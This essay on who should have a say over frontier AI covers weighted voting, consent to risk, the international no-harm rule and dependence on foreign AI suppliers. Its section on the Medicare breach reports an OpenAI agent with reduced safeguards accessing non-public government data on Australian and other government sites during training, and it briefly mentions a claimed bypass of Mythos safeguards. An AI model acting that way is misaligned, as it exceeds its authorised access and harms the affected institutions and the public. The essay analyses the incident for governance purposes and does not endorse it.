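Another way to apply "one person, one vote" to blocks of different sizes is to weight each block's vote by the square root of its population. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, find that this rule is right if people's preferences don't depend on where they live. If opinion divides along national lines, plain population soon becomes the better rule. The square roots here are about 3.2, 5.5 and 7.7, so C could no longer win alone, and any two states would beat the third, as with equal votes.

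A state's share of the votes can also differ from its power. Under votes by stake, B has 30 votes and C has 20, but each can win only with A, so B's extra 10 votes gain it nothing. A in effect has a veto, though it can't win alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recognise this problem but still think votes should follow stakes, partly because the gap between votes and power matters little in large electorates. But it could matter a good deal in a council of states.

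### When states dispute the stakes

A's stake of 50 is an estimate. Suppose it consists of 20 for lost jobs and 30 for a 10% chance that hackers will use the model to do damage worth 300. If the true chance is 5%, A's stake is 35 and it loses to B and C by 50 to 35. If the chance is 15%, A's stake is 65 and it wins by 65 to 50. Probably no one could estimate the chance of such an attack to within five percentage points.

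States would also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes, as Goodin warns about voters in general. If all three doubled their stated stakes, the result would still be a tie. If only B and C doubled theirs, they would beat A by 100 to 50, and A would lose for being honest. An independent assessor might help, but it would need information that the developers hold, and whoever appointed it could influence the result.

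Goodin himself prefers a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone has one vote for representatives. If it dealt with many subjects, people with little at stake in one would probably have more at stake in another. Stakes might not balance out in a body that dealt only with AI, and Goodin has the same worry about water boards. He also mentions schemes in which each voter has an equal number of points to spend over a year. If A spent 50 of its 100 points on the delay, it would have only 50 left for everything else. That discourages A from exaggerating, but its spending shows only which decisions matter most to A, not whether they matter more to A than to C.

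These disputes are a serious problem for a weighted vote, but they hardly affect consultation. The company can listen to A's objections without knowing whether A's stake is 35 or 65.

### Starting from existing institutions

Macdonald looks for a version of the all-affected principle that real institutions could use. It starts with bodies that already govern some part of life, including companies and NGOs as well as states, and then identifies the people they affect. Because these bodies already exist, researchers can study what they do, and nobody has to consider every possible decision.

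Many of these bodies govern together, with no one in charge. Land disputes between palm oil companies and villagers, for example, involve governments, a World Bank complaints office and an industry certification group. There may be no single decision for the villagers to vote on. Macdonald therefore counts actions other than voting, such as protesting, withholding money or refusing to cooperate, as ways of influencing institutions, and thinks people need the security and resources to use them.

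Macdonald also narrows the principle, giving people a claim to be included only in institutions that can do a good deal to advance their interests. Companies' consultations with the communities they pollute are often little more than public relations, because the companies are not equipped to give people what they want. A community may gain more by joining others to set up a regulator. On this reading, Malawi should probably seek a place among like-minded states that set standards for testing AI, rather than a seat at OpenAI.

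That may be good advice, but it is an odd account of what people are entitled to. It implies that the less a company can do for outsiders, the weaker their claim to take part in its decisions, even if those decisions hurt them badly. Macdonald accepts that this approach can preserve or even reinforce unjust inequalities, because it concerns which institutions deserve support, not what justice requires. A government that claims a say as a matter of justice therefore needs a further argument.

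### Who may decide on other people's behalf

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal set a more demanding standard in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They hold that the people whom AI affects should together decide the goals of AI governance, with a direct or indirect say on equal terms. Wider access to AI products, which is often what companies mean by "democratising" AI, doesn't meet this standard. Nor does a chance to comment on how to carry out goals that others have chosen.

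Companies can't act on the public's behalf, because nobody has authorised them to. EU citizens authorise the European Parliament by electing it, and their governments delegate authority to the European Commission by appointing its members. States have given the Red Cross a role in monitoring the laws of war. A company can support transparency and accountability without such authority. By the same test, the auditors whom American companies are to hire under the White House accord represent nobody abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute has authority delegated by an elected government, but this doesn't entitle it to speak for Australians.

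Erman and Furendal largely take the all-affected principle for granted, so they offer little to persuade someone who thinks only subjection gives a right to decide. It is also unclear how much of a say they would require in practice. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count open consultation as one way for the public to have a direct say. But whoever runs a consultation can reject what people tell them, which is hard to reconcile with deciding on equal terms.

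Tallberg and colleagues also distinguish access to power from how decision-makers exercise it. OpenAI could exercise its power more openly by publishing every test result and explaining every release, while still giving outsiders no access to its decisions.

### Can governments hold the claim for their people?

The all-affected principle gives claims to individuals, but in practice governments would have to press those claims. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think people should represent themselves where they can, and a trustee should represent them where they can't. They are thinking of children and people with serious cognitive disabilities, but the idea extends fairly naturally to eight billion people who can't all attend a meeting about Astra. The right trustee is whoever is most likely to take proper account of a person's interests.

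An elected government is an obvious candidate to represent its people, and its voters have authorised it, but it may represent many of them badly. Suppose people with 20 of state A's 50 units of stake oppose the delay. A's government still casts all 50 votes for the delay, so the vote is tied. If each person's stake counted separately, and everyone in B and C opposed the delay, it would lose by 70 to 30.

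An unelected government lacks this authorisation, but its people are still affected. If other states excluded it, those people would lose their only official voice because of a government they didn't choose. Rawls would let the governments of "decent" peoples speak for them even without elections.

Whether such a government makes a good trustee depends partly on the decision. It probably wants to protect hospitals from hackers as much as its people do, but it may also want a model that can identify dissidents. If votes were allocated by stake, the danger to those dissidents would give the government more votes, which it could cast for releasing the model. Chinese citizens, who can't vote out the government that regulates China's developers, face a similar problem inside a leading state.

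The problem is smaller for weaker forms of say. Even an unelected government has a good claim to be informed, because it can pass a warning on to its hospitals. If developers consult it, they can also consult doctors, trade unions or exiles from the country. A vote is different because whoever casts it must be entitled to do so for everyone else in the country.

### Inventions and trade

Ordinary decisions affect foreigners all the time. If Chilean vineyards start to sell good wine cheaply, some French growers may go out of business, but few people would think the growers should have had a vote on what Chileans planted. Robert Nozick gave another example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice deeply affects all of them, but that doesn't give them a right to vote on whom she marries.

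Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that the woman has by far the most at stake, but that would still leave the men some votes, which is hard to accept. The better answer is that some choices belong to a person whatever their effect on others. Goodin accepts this, since he thinks democratic authority should not intrude on private life. Training a frontier model is far less private than marrying, and governments already regulate other industries that can endanger the public, so OpenAI would have a weaker case for saying that what it builds is its own business.

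Trade is a closer comparison. French drinkers can refuse Chilean wine and the French government can help set the rules for importing it, so the French already have considerable control over how it affects them. Much of this is also true of AI. Australia can ban a chatbot from its schools, and Australians can choose not to pay for it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept consumer choice as a legitimate form of power in a well-functioning market, though they doubt that being able to walk away can replace a say when people's interests are complicated.

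But Australians couldn't protect their data portal by refusing to buy from OpenAI, and no Australian law could stop the company from training its agents in America. The comparison with wine fails for effects that outsiders can't avoid through their own choices or laws. If being affected supports a claim to take part in OpenAI's decisions, it does so mainly when the company imposes a risk on people who haven't accepted it.

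## Risks and harms that cross borders

A person can object when someone else puts her in danger. If a man stores explosives in his garage, the woman next door can demand a good reason for it, whether she is rich or poor, and even if a national border runs between their houses.

A person has a claim not to be put at serious risk by others without justification. This claim is a right, so it is more than a humanitarian claim, but it doesn't depend on a shared political order. Even Nagel's view leaves room for it, through his condition about harm. The claim is especially useful to Australia, which can get little from humanitarian claims.

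Philosophers disagree about whether a man whose explosives endanger his neighbour has wronged him if they never go off. Claire Finkelstein argues in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that exposure to risk is itself a harm because it worsens a person's prospects. Critics reply that a risk harms nobody if the feared event never happens. John Oberdiek, in "Towards a Right Against Risking" (2009), compares risk to traps hidden in a field, which leave a walker fewer safe routes even if he never steps on one.

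This dispute matters more for whether states can claim compensation than for whether they can claim a say. When a company starts a training run, nobody knows whether it will go wrong, so a right that arose only once damage occurred would come too late to affect the decision to start.

### Consent to risk

A surgeon may take a 1% risk with a patient's life if the patient has agreed to the operation, but taking the same risk without asking would be outrageous. The simplest general rule would be that nobody may expose other people to a risk without their consent.

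A rule requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid almost all activity. In "Imposing Risks" (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses the tiny chance that someone who lights a gas stove will cause an explosion and kill a neighbour. Under this rule, that person would have to ask the neighbour first. Drivers would need permission from every pedestrian, and airlines from everyone under their routes. One person in eight billion could stop a company from training a model that would save Malawian children from fever, if the model posed even a slight risk to him.

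Perhaps only risks above a certain level should require consent. But small risks add up. If a thousand activities each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in a thousand. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper about a physics experiment that some people feared could destroy the Earth, notes that limits of one in a million are quite common, for example in guidelines on nuclear waste. But with eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The paper considers a limit far below one in a quadrillion a year for such a risk, though it concedes that this may be too strict once the benefits of research are counted. No frontier developer could show that its models meet such a limit.

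Nozick considered letting people take risks with others if they compensate anyone they injure. This works fairly well for a hacked website, because an AI company can pay for the repairs, but badly for a catastrophe, because nobody can compensate the dead and the company may run out of money long before it has paid the survivors. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) suggests a scheme borrowed from nuclear energy, in which private insurers pay first, national funds cover what remains, and governments together act as the final guarantor. It also warns that public money can let companies keep their profits while taxpayers cover the losses.

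Other writers look at whether people share risks fairly. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972) that drivers expose one another to much the same dangers, so none has a special complaint. But a pilot who flies over houses exposes the people below to a danger they do not impose on him. With frontier AI, Malawians are in a similar position to the people below, because nothing they build puts Americans at a comparable risk.

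In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, traffic endangers a pedestrian who never drives, but it also brings her food and may one day include the ambulance she needs.

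Hansson's position is the most convincing of these. It allows people to drive without everybody's permission, but it doesn't allow a company to put Malawians in serious danger purely for other people's profit. It gives no individual a veto. Somebody still has to judge whether the system is fair and whether Malawians gain from it, and a company that profits from the risk is badly placed to do so, which is a good reason to consult Malawians.

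Governments can accept some risks on behalf of their people. When Australia lets OpenAI sell ChatGPT, it accepts the ordinary risks of the product, such as bad advice, but it has not agreed to let OpenAI train agents that break into Australian websites.

### How much risk a leading state would accept

A short calculation shows how much it can matter who gains from a risk and who bears it. Suppose a government must decide whether a company may train a model. The model will bring the world a gain *B*, but with probability *p* it will also cause a catastrophe in which the world loses *L*. The government's own people get a share *b* of the gain and bear a share *s* of the loss.

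If the government counts everyone's interests equally, it will allow the training when the gain exceeds the expected loss *pL*. It therefore accepts any probability below *B*/*L*. If it counts only its own people, it compares their gain, *bB*, with their expected loss, *psL*, and allows the training when

*p* < (*b*/*s*)(*B*/*L*).

The state and the world as a whole have the same limit on the risk they would accept if the state's share of the gain, *b*, equals its share of the loss, *s*. But if *b* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.04, the state tolerates ten times the risk that the world would accept. These figures are illustrative. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, which is a reasonable guess at its share of the deaths in a worldwide catastrophe, but the 40% is an assumption.

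If the gain is 100 units and the loss is 10,000, the world should accept a risk of up to 1%, while the leading state would accept up to 10%. The table shows each party's expected gain minus its expected loss.

| Probability of catastrophe | Leading state | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +38 | +12 | +50 |
| 0.8% | +36.8 | −16.8 | +20 |
| 5% | +20 | −420 | −400 |
| 12% | −8 | −1,092 | −1,100 |

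At a 5% risk, the leading state would go ahead because its people expect to gain 20 units, even though everyone else expects to lose 420. No payment could make this acceptable to both sides, because the world as a whole expects to lose. At a 0.8% risk, the leading state could pay the others 16.8 units to cover their expected loss and still expect to gain 20. A claim to benefit can therefore help justify a risk, but only up to the point where the world stops gaining overall.

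Outsiders are biased too. In this example they get 60 units of the gain and bear 9,600 of the loss, so they would reject any risk above 0.625%. With a veto and no compensation, they would block some projects that are good for the world as a whole. The calculation is a reason not to leave the decision to the leading state alone, but it doesn't support handing it to outsiders.

The formula counts the gain as certain, even if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe also wiped out the gain, the limits would be about 0.99% for the world and 9.1% for the state, which hardly changes the comparison. The formula also measures gains and deaths on one scale, which many people would deny is possible.

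More importantly, the state in the example gives no weight to foreigners' interests. If it gave them a tenth of the weight it gives its own people's, its limit would drop from 10% to about 3.4%. Even modest concern for outsiders therefore makes a large difference, though the limit would still be more than three times what the world should accept.

Population may be a poor guide to how much of the harm each country would suffer. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that many developing countries are among the most exposed to AI-assisted biological attacks and hacking, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their computer networks are poorly defended. The leading state would tolerate a risk of 20% if this exposure left it with only 2% of the loss. Ryan was replying to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies should coordinate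 the regulation of frontier AI among themselves. He objects that a failure of control would also harm states outside the coalition.

The example also leaves out the leading state's rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China could lead to war or to the loss of human control over AI, and that neither country can be sure of winning. A leading state that pauses still faces the danger from its rival's models and may also lose its share of the gain, so pausing is less attractive than the formula implies.

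Self-interest might still be enough to make both competing states stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a follower, and finds that both will pause if the risk is high enough for each of them. It puts the chance of a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control, at 15%. At that level, the leading state in the example would stop even if it ignored the harm to foreigners. But in other cases the model predicts a race, or a follower that uses the leader's caution to overtake it. Self-interest also stops the leading state in the example only once the risk reaches 10%, so it doesn't protect outsiders when the risk is between 1% and 10%.

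Companies have even less reason to be careful than states, because they bear a smaller part of the loss. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm deciding how widely to use AI that hackers might exploit. If outsiders lose three dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the firm counts only a quarter of the damage and uses more AI than is best for society. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes that a developer put down a deposit before release. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it released a highly capable system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

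So far, *p* has been treated as known, but it is not. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something equally bad, so the term covered events much smaller than the end of civilisation. The paper acknowledges that the experts may be biased upwards, and claims only that their estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. A factor of ten is as large as the gap between the leading state's limit and the world's. Two honest governments could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model was safe enough, even if both cared equally about everyone.

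### The no-harm rule

International law already gives states a claim against one another based on risk. Under the no-harm rule, a state must take due care to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from significantly harming other states.

The rule against cross-border harm goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000. In its final decision, in 1941, it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal set limits on how the smelter could operate but did not close it.

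Canada was held responsible for the damage from the smelter even though a private company owned it. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and neither leading AI state has done so for AI. In general, a state is not responsible for everything that companies on its territory do. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if, for example, the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control. Nothing on the public record suggests that the US government told OpenAI's agents to enter Australian websites. But a government can still break its own duty by failing to regulate a dangerous industry with due care.

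The commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out what this care involves in separate articles on preventing transboundary harm, also from 2001. They cover activities likely to cause significant harm abroad and those with a low probability of causing disaster there. If they applied to a training run in Texas, the United States would have to require authorisation for it and assess the risk. It would also have to notify the states likely to suffer harm, send them the technical information and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding whether to authorise the run. Those states could ask for consultations to seek a solution acceptable to both sides. If the talks failed, the United States could still authorise the run, but it would have to take the other states' interests into account.

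Australia would therefore have a right to be informed and consulted but no veto. The United States could also withhold information vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, and it could probably claim that much of the important information about a frontier model falls into these categories. In an emergency, it would have to warn without delay the states likely to be affected. The articles never became a treaty, though parts of them reflect duties that international courts have recognised.

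The articles also cover only harm through "physical consequences", because the commission wanted to exclude the effects of decisions such as raising interest rates. Jobs lost to AI in Malawi would almost certainly fall outside them. If someone designed a virus with a model's help, the effects would be physical, but a lawyer could argue that the criminal caused them, not the training run. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital would be a hard case, because its effects would be physical but nothing physical would have crossed the border.

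States also have a broader duty not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, and this may fill some of the gap. The International Court of Justice stated the duty in the Corfu Channel case (1949), which arose after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts of how international law applies to computer attacks, extends the duty to hacking with serious consequences. Governments disagree about whether that extension is binding law, and a state that doesn't know what its companies are doing can say it didn't knowingly allow the harm.

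In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the no-harm rule to climate change in an advisory opinion. The court said that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction from causing significant harm to the climate, and that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies. It rejected the argument that no one is responsible for harm that has many causes. The opinion is not binding, but it shows that the rule covers much more than local pollution from a single source.

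The court might not say the same about AI. On climate it could rely on widely accepted science, several treaties and decades of measurements. Governments have nothing similar for loss of control over AI. The reasoning about private companies should apply to AI more easily, since it would be odd if the United States had to regulate a smelter that poisoned Canadian farms but could ignore a developer whose AI agents damaged Canadian hospitals.

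### Must states regulate AI as a catastrophic risk?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law requires states to act in advance against the risk of human extinction from AI. They accept that nobody knows how likely extinction is, and rely on the precautionary principle, which says that states should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They regard this as a general principle of international law, and derive the duty to act from it combined with the human right to life.

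The argument avoids the limit to physical consequences and doesn't require a known probability of harm. The 2025 climate opinion gives it some support, because the court treated precaution as part of due care. But the precautionary principle's legal status is weaker than the argument needs. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what it requires.

They also start from the widely shared view that the risk of extinction from AI is greater than zero. Many other activities also carry some risk of extinction, including some physics experiments and research on viruses. The size of the possible loss is a reason to take AI more seriously than most of these, but a government still has to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. Precaution may also favour faster development, if a more capable model would help to stop a pandemic.

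It is also unclear to whom states owe the obligation. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's territory or under its control. The United States has long resisted a wider reading of the main treaty on the right to life, and China has signed that treaty but not ratified it. If an American model endangered the lives of Malawians, they would have a strong moral complaint but a much less certain legal claim against the United States.

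Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate but not a duty to consult. The United States could test every model carefully and forbid the dangerous ones without asking any other government. Other states could complain if it failed to regulate at all. To claim a say in the rules, they would also have to argue that a state which gains so much from the risk is a poor judge of how much of it others should bear.

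### The Medicare breach

A much smaller harm has already happened in Australia. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending and that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

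OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done until 54 days after the breach, and it then did not tell Australia for another 29 days.

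Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

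The Australian parliament set up a committee on AI in August, before it knew of the breach. At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that he now thought it was better to report even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Sam Altman, who runs the company, declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

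On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese to recommend that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. That condition would not apply to a model that OpenAI trains in Texas.

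The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it was also considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that, in the meantime, the government's review of the incident has not changed what companies must do, because it only asks officials to consider reporting rules.

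The committee published its final report in late November. Its 46 recommendations include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and employee-level access for evaluators. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes the suggestion that companies training abroad could meet the same requirements through a network of national AI safety institutes. This would give Australia some information about training runs in America if the company and the other institutes cooperated.

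### What a duty to notify would have changed

When the breach happened, OpenAI could decide for itself whether to tell Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the committee and said they would welcome a reporting law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the time that European data protection law gives companies to report leaks of personal data. Counting from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. It could have repaired the portal sooner, leaving less time for anyone else to find and use the same weakness. The reporting rule would not have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI didn't know about it. To shorten that period, the law would have had to require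 OpenAI to watch its agents more closely during training. OpenAI says it has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a run when a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't.

Where the notice goes also matters. OpenAI's email went to a general inbox, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. A direct line to a national cyber office could have removed most of that delay at little cost. The *Terms of Reference* for the government's review, issued by the prime minister's department (PM&C), asked what AI companies should have to report and how agencies should pass the information on.

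A company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has a reason not to look hard for incidents. The committee recommends that regulators not be able to use information from certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. That seems a sensible compromise, since Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. A victim that has no right to be told can't use any of its other rights when only the developer knows that something went wrong.

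A right to be consulted could have done more. If OpenAI had told Australia before June that it planned to give agents with reduced safeguards access to the internet, Australia could have asked it to keep them off government websites or monitor them in real time. OpenAI might have agreed, because both measures are cheap compared with a training run. But an agent might visit websites in nearly every country, so common rules for such tests would be more practical than separate talks with each one.

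The no-harm rule would probably not have required any of this, because it concerns significant harm and Albanese described the direct effects as minor. The rule would apply more clearly if an agent disabled a hospital. Due care would then seem to require the United States to already have a way to learn of such incidents from its companies and pass on a warning.

Other countries have the same gap in their law. In Britain, a parliamentary committee listed the lack of compulsory reporting among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Britain and Australia can close the gap by requiring reports from companies that want to do business there. Malawi could pass the same law, but OpenAI would lose little by ignoring it, so Malawians would depend mainly on the United States to make its companies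 report harm abroad.

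## Dependence on systems that others control

Suppose the United States did everything Malawi could ask, including making its companies report every breach within hours and letting Malawian clinics use the best American models almost free. Malawians would be safer and healthier, but only for as long as officials in Washington chose. Republican philosophers, named for the Roman republic and not the American party, think Malawians would still have a complaint. They hold that a people is free only if nobody else can interfere with it at will. They call being subject to such a power domination, even if whoever holds it never uses it.

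### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive this idea, used an old Roman example in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave may have a kind master who never beats him and lets him do much as he pleases. But the master could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to watch his moods and keep him happy. If a law took away the master's power to beat him, the slave would be freer, even if the master behaved exactly as before.

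In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit applied the idea of domination to states. If a strong state could threaten a weak neighbour with impunity, the neighbour's government has reason to ask what the strong state will tolerate before making any decision, even if no threat ever comes. Pettit argued that peoples with representative governments should arrange their relations so that none of them is in the weak neighbour's position. Pettit's "The Globalized Republican Ideal" says that companies can dominate a people too, so the argument can apply to Anthropic as well as to the US government.

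In "Republicanism and Global Justice" (2010), Cécile Laborde draws on the same ideal to demand both that people be lifted out of absolute poverty and that large inequalities be reduced by curbing the power of dominant states (quoted in Enroth, *On the Uses of Republican Theory*). Only the second demand could help Australia, which is a rich country. In *What is a Free State?*, Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni add that globalisation creates new ways for other states and private bodies to dominate a state.

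Pettit thinks only states that represent their people have a claim not to be dominated. Gädeke (2016) disagrees in *The Domination of States*. She argues that whoever dominates an unelected government also dominates the people under it, because this domination takes away some of their basic power to shape their own institutions. Her argument seems right for AI, since a foreign power that can switch off the systems a country's hospitals depend on has power over the patients, whether or not they chose their government.

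Being weaker than another state is not yet domination. Three conditions, adapted from Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), help to identify it:

1. One party depends on another for something important.
2. It cannot leave the relationship without a heavy cost.
3. The other party can change the terms or end the relationship without having to answer for it.

A relationship is not domination if even one of the conditions is missing. An airline passenger depends on the pilot and can't get off, but the pilot has to obey rules that others enforce. A baker can be as rude as he likes, but his customers can buy their bread elsewhere.

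### Who could use Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

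Later that month, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos at the time.

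The first large group of foreign users came on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners and the US government. Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times named fourteen, citing one unnamed person, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces the list. Eight are European, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and the others are Japan, South Korea, India, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. India is the only one that is not rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

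It is less clear which foreign governments got access. Anthropic's announcement mentions governments mainly as users of the software that its new partners maintain. Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing* cites unnamed sources for the claim that access would extend to NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK.

By 12 June, Anthropic had launched a successor, Mythos 5, and Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards. That day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it would need a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have got around the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security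 concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, the order covered all foreign nationals, including Britons and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

According to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, so the foreign organisations that had joined ten days earlier presumably kept access to Mythos Preview, though they could not use its successor.

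American users got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). These partners were around 100 US organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

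In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners the government approved. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

So Anthropic chose the first users, consulted the US government about the next group, and then had to follow the Commerce Department's orders. Nothing on the public record suggests that any foreign government took part in these decisions. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

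### How far the conditions hold

The third condition clearly holds for foreign customers. The Commerce Department didn't have to give them reasons or hear their objections, and they couldn't vote it out.

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law would give foreigners some protection, because officials would have to apply published criteria instead of acting on a suspicion. But New Zealanders, unlike Americans, couldn't change the law through Congress.

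The first condition is harder to establish. Fable and Mythos 5 were new when the government restricted them, so few customers can have depended on them yet. The June episode is therefore better evidence of the US government's power than of any great harm. Dependence could grow quickly, though. Anthropic estimates that an attack on the software of a typical Glasswing partner could affect more than 100 million people. It also expects other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Attackers may then be able to use such a model to break into a hospital network that can't use one to check its own systems.

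Whether the second condition holds depends on the alternatives. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a report from Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that states without frontier models have to choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government can restrict the service, hold back the best capabilities or impose bad terms of trade. It may also be able to steal data, and the models may carry its values. If they don't adopt these systems, they risk falling far behind in productivity, science and military strength.

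A simple formula shows what this price means for a state's freedom. Let *F* be the yearly value to a state of access to frontier models, after it has paid for them, *A* the value of the best alternative, and *C* the one-off cost of switching. If the supplier cuts the state off, the state loses

*H* = *F* − *A* + *C*

in the first year. Suppose that for New Zealand *F* is 100, *A* is 70 and *C* is 20. *H* is then 50. If the US government threatened to cut it off unless it changed its policy on, say, fishing rights or visits by warships, New Zealand would save money by giving in to any demand that cost it less than 50. This is the size of the American hold over New Zealand, and it exists whether or not anyone makes a threat.

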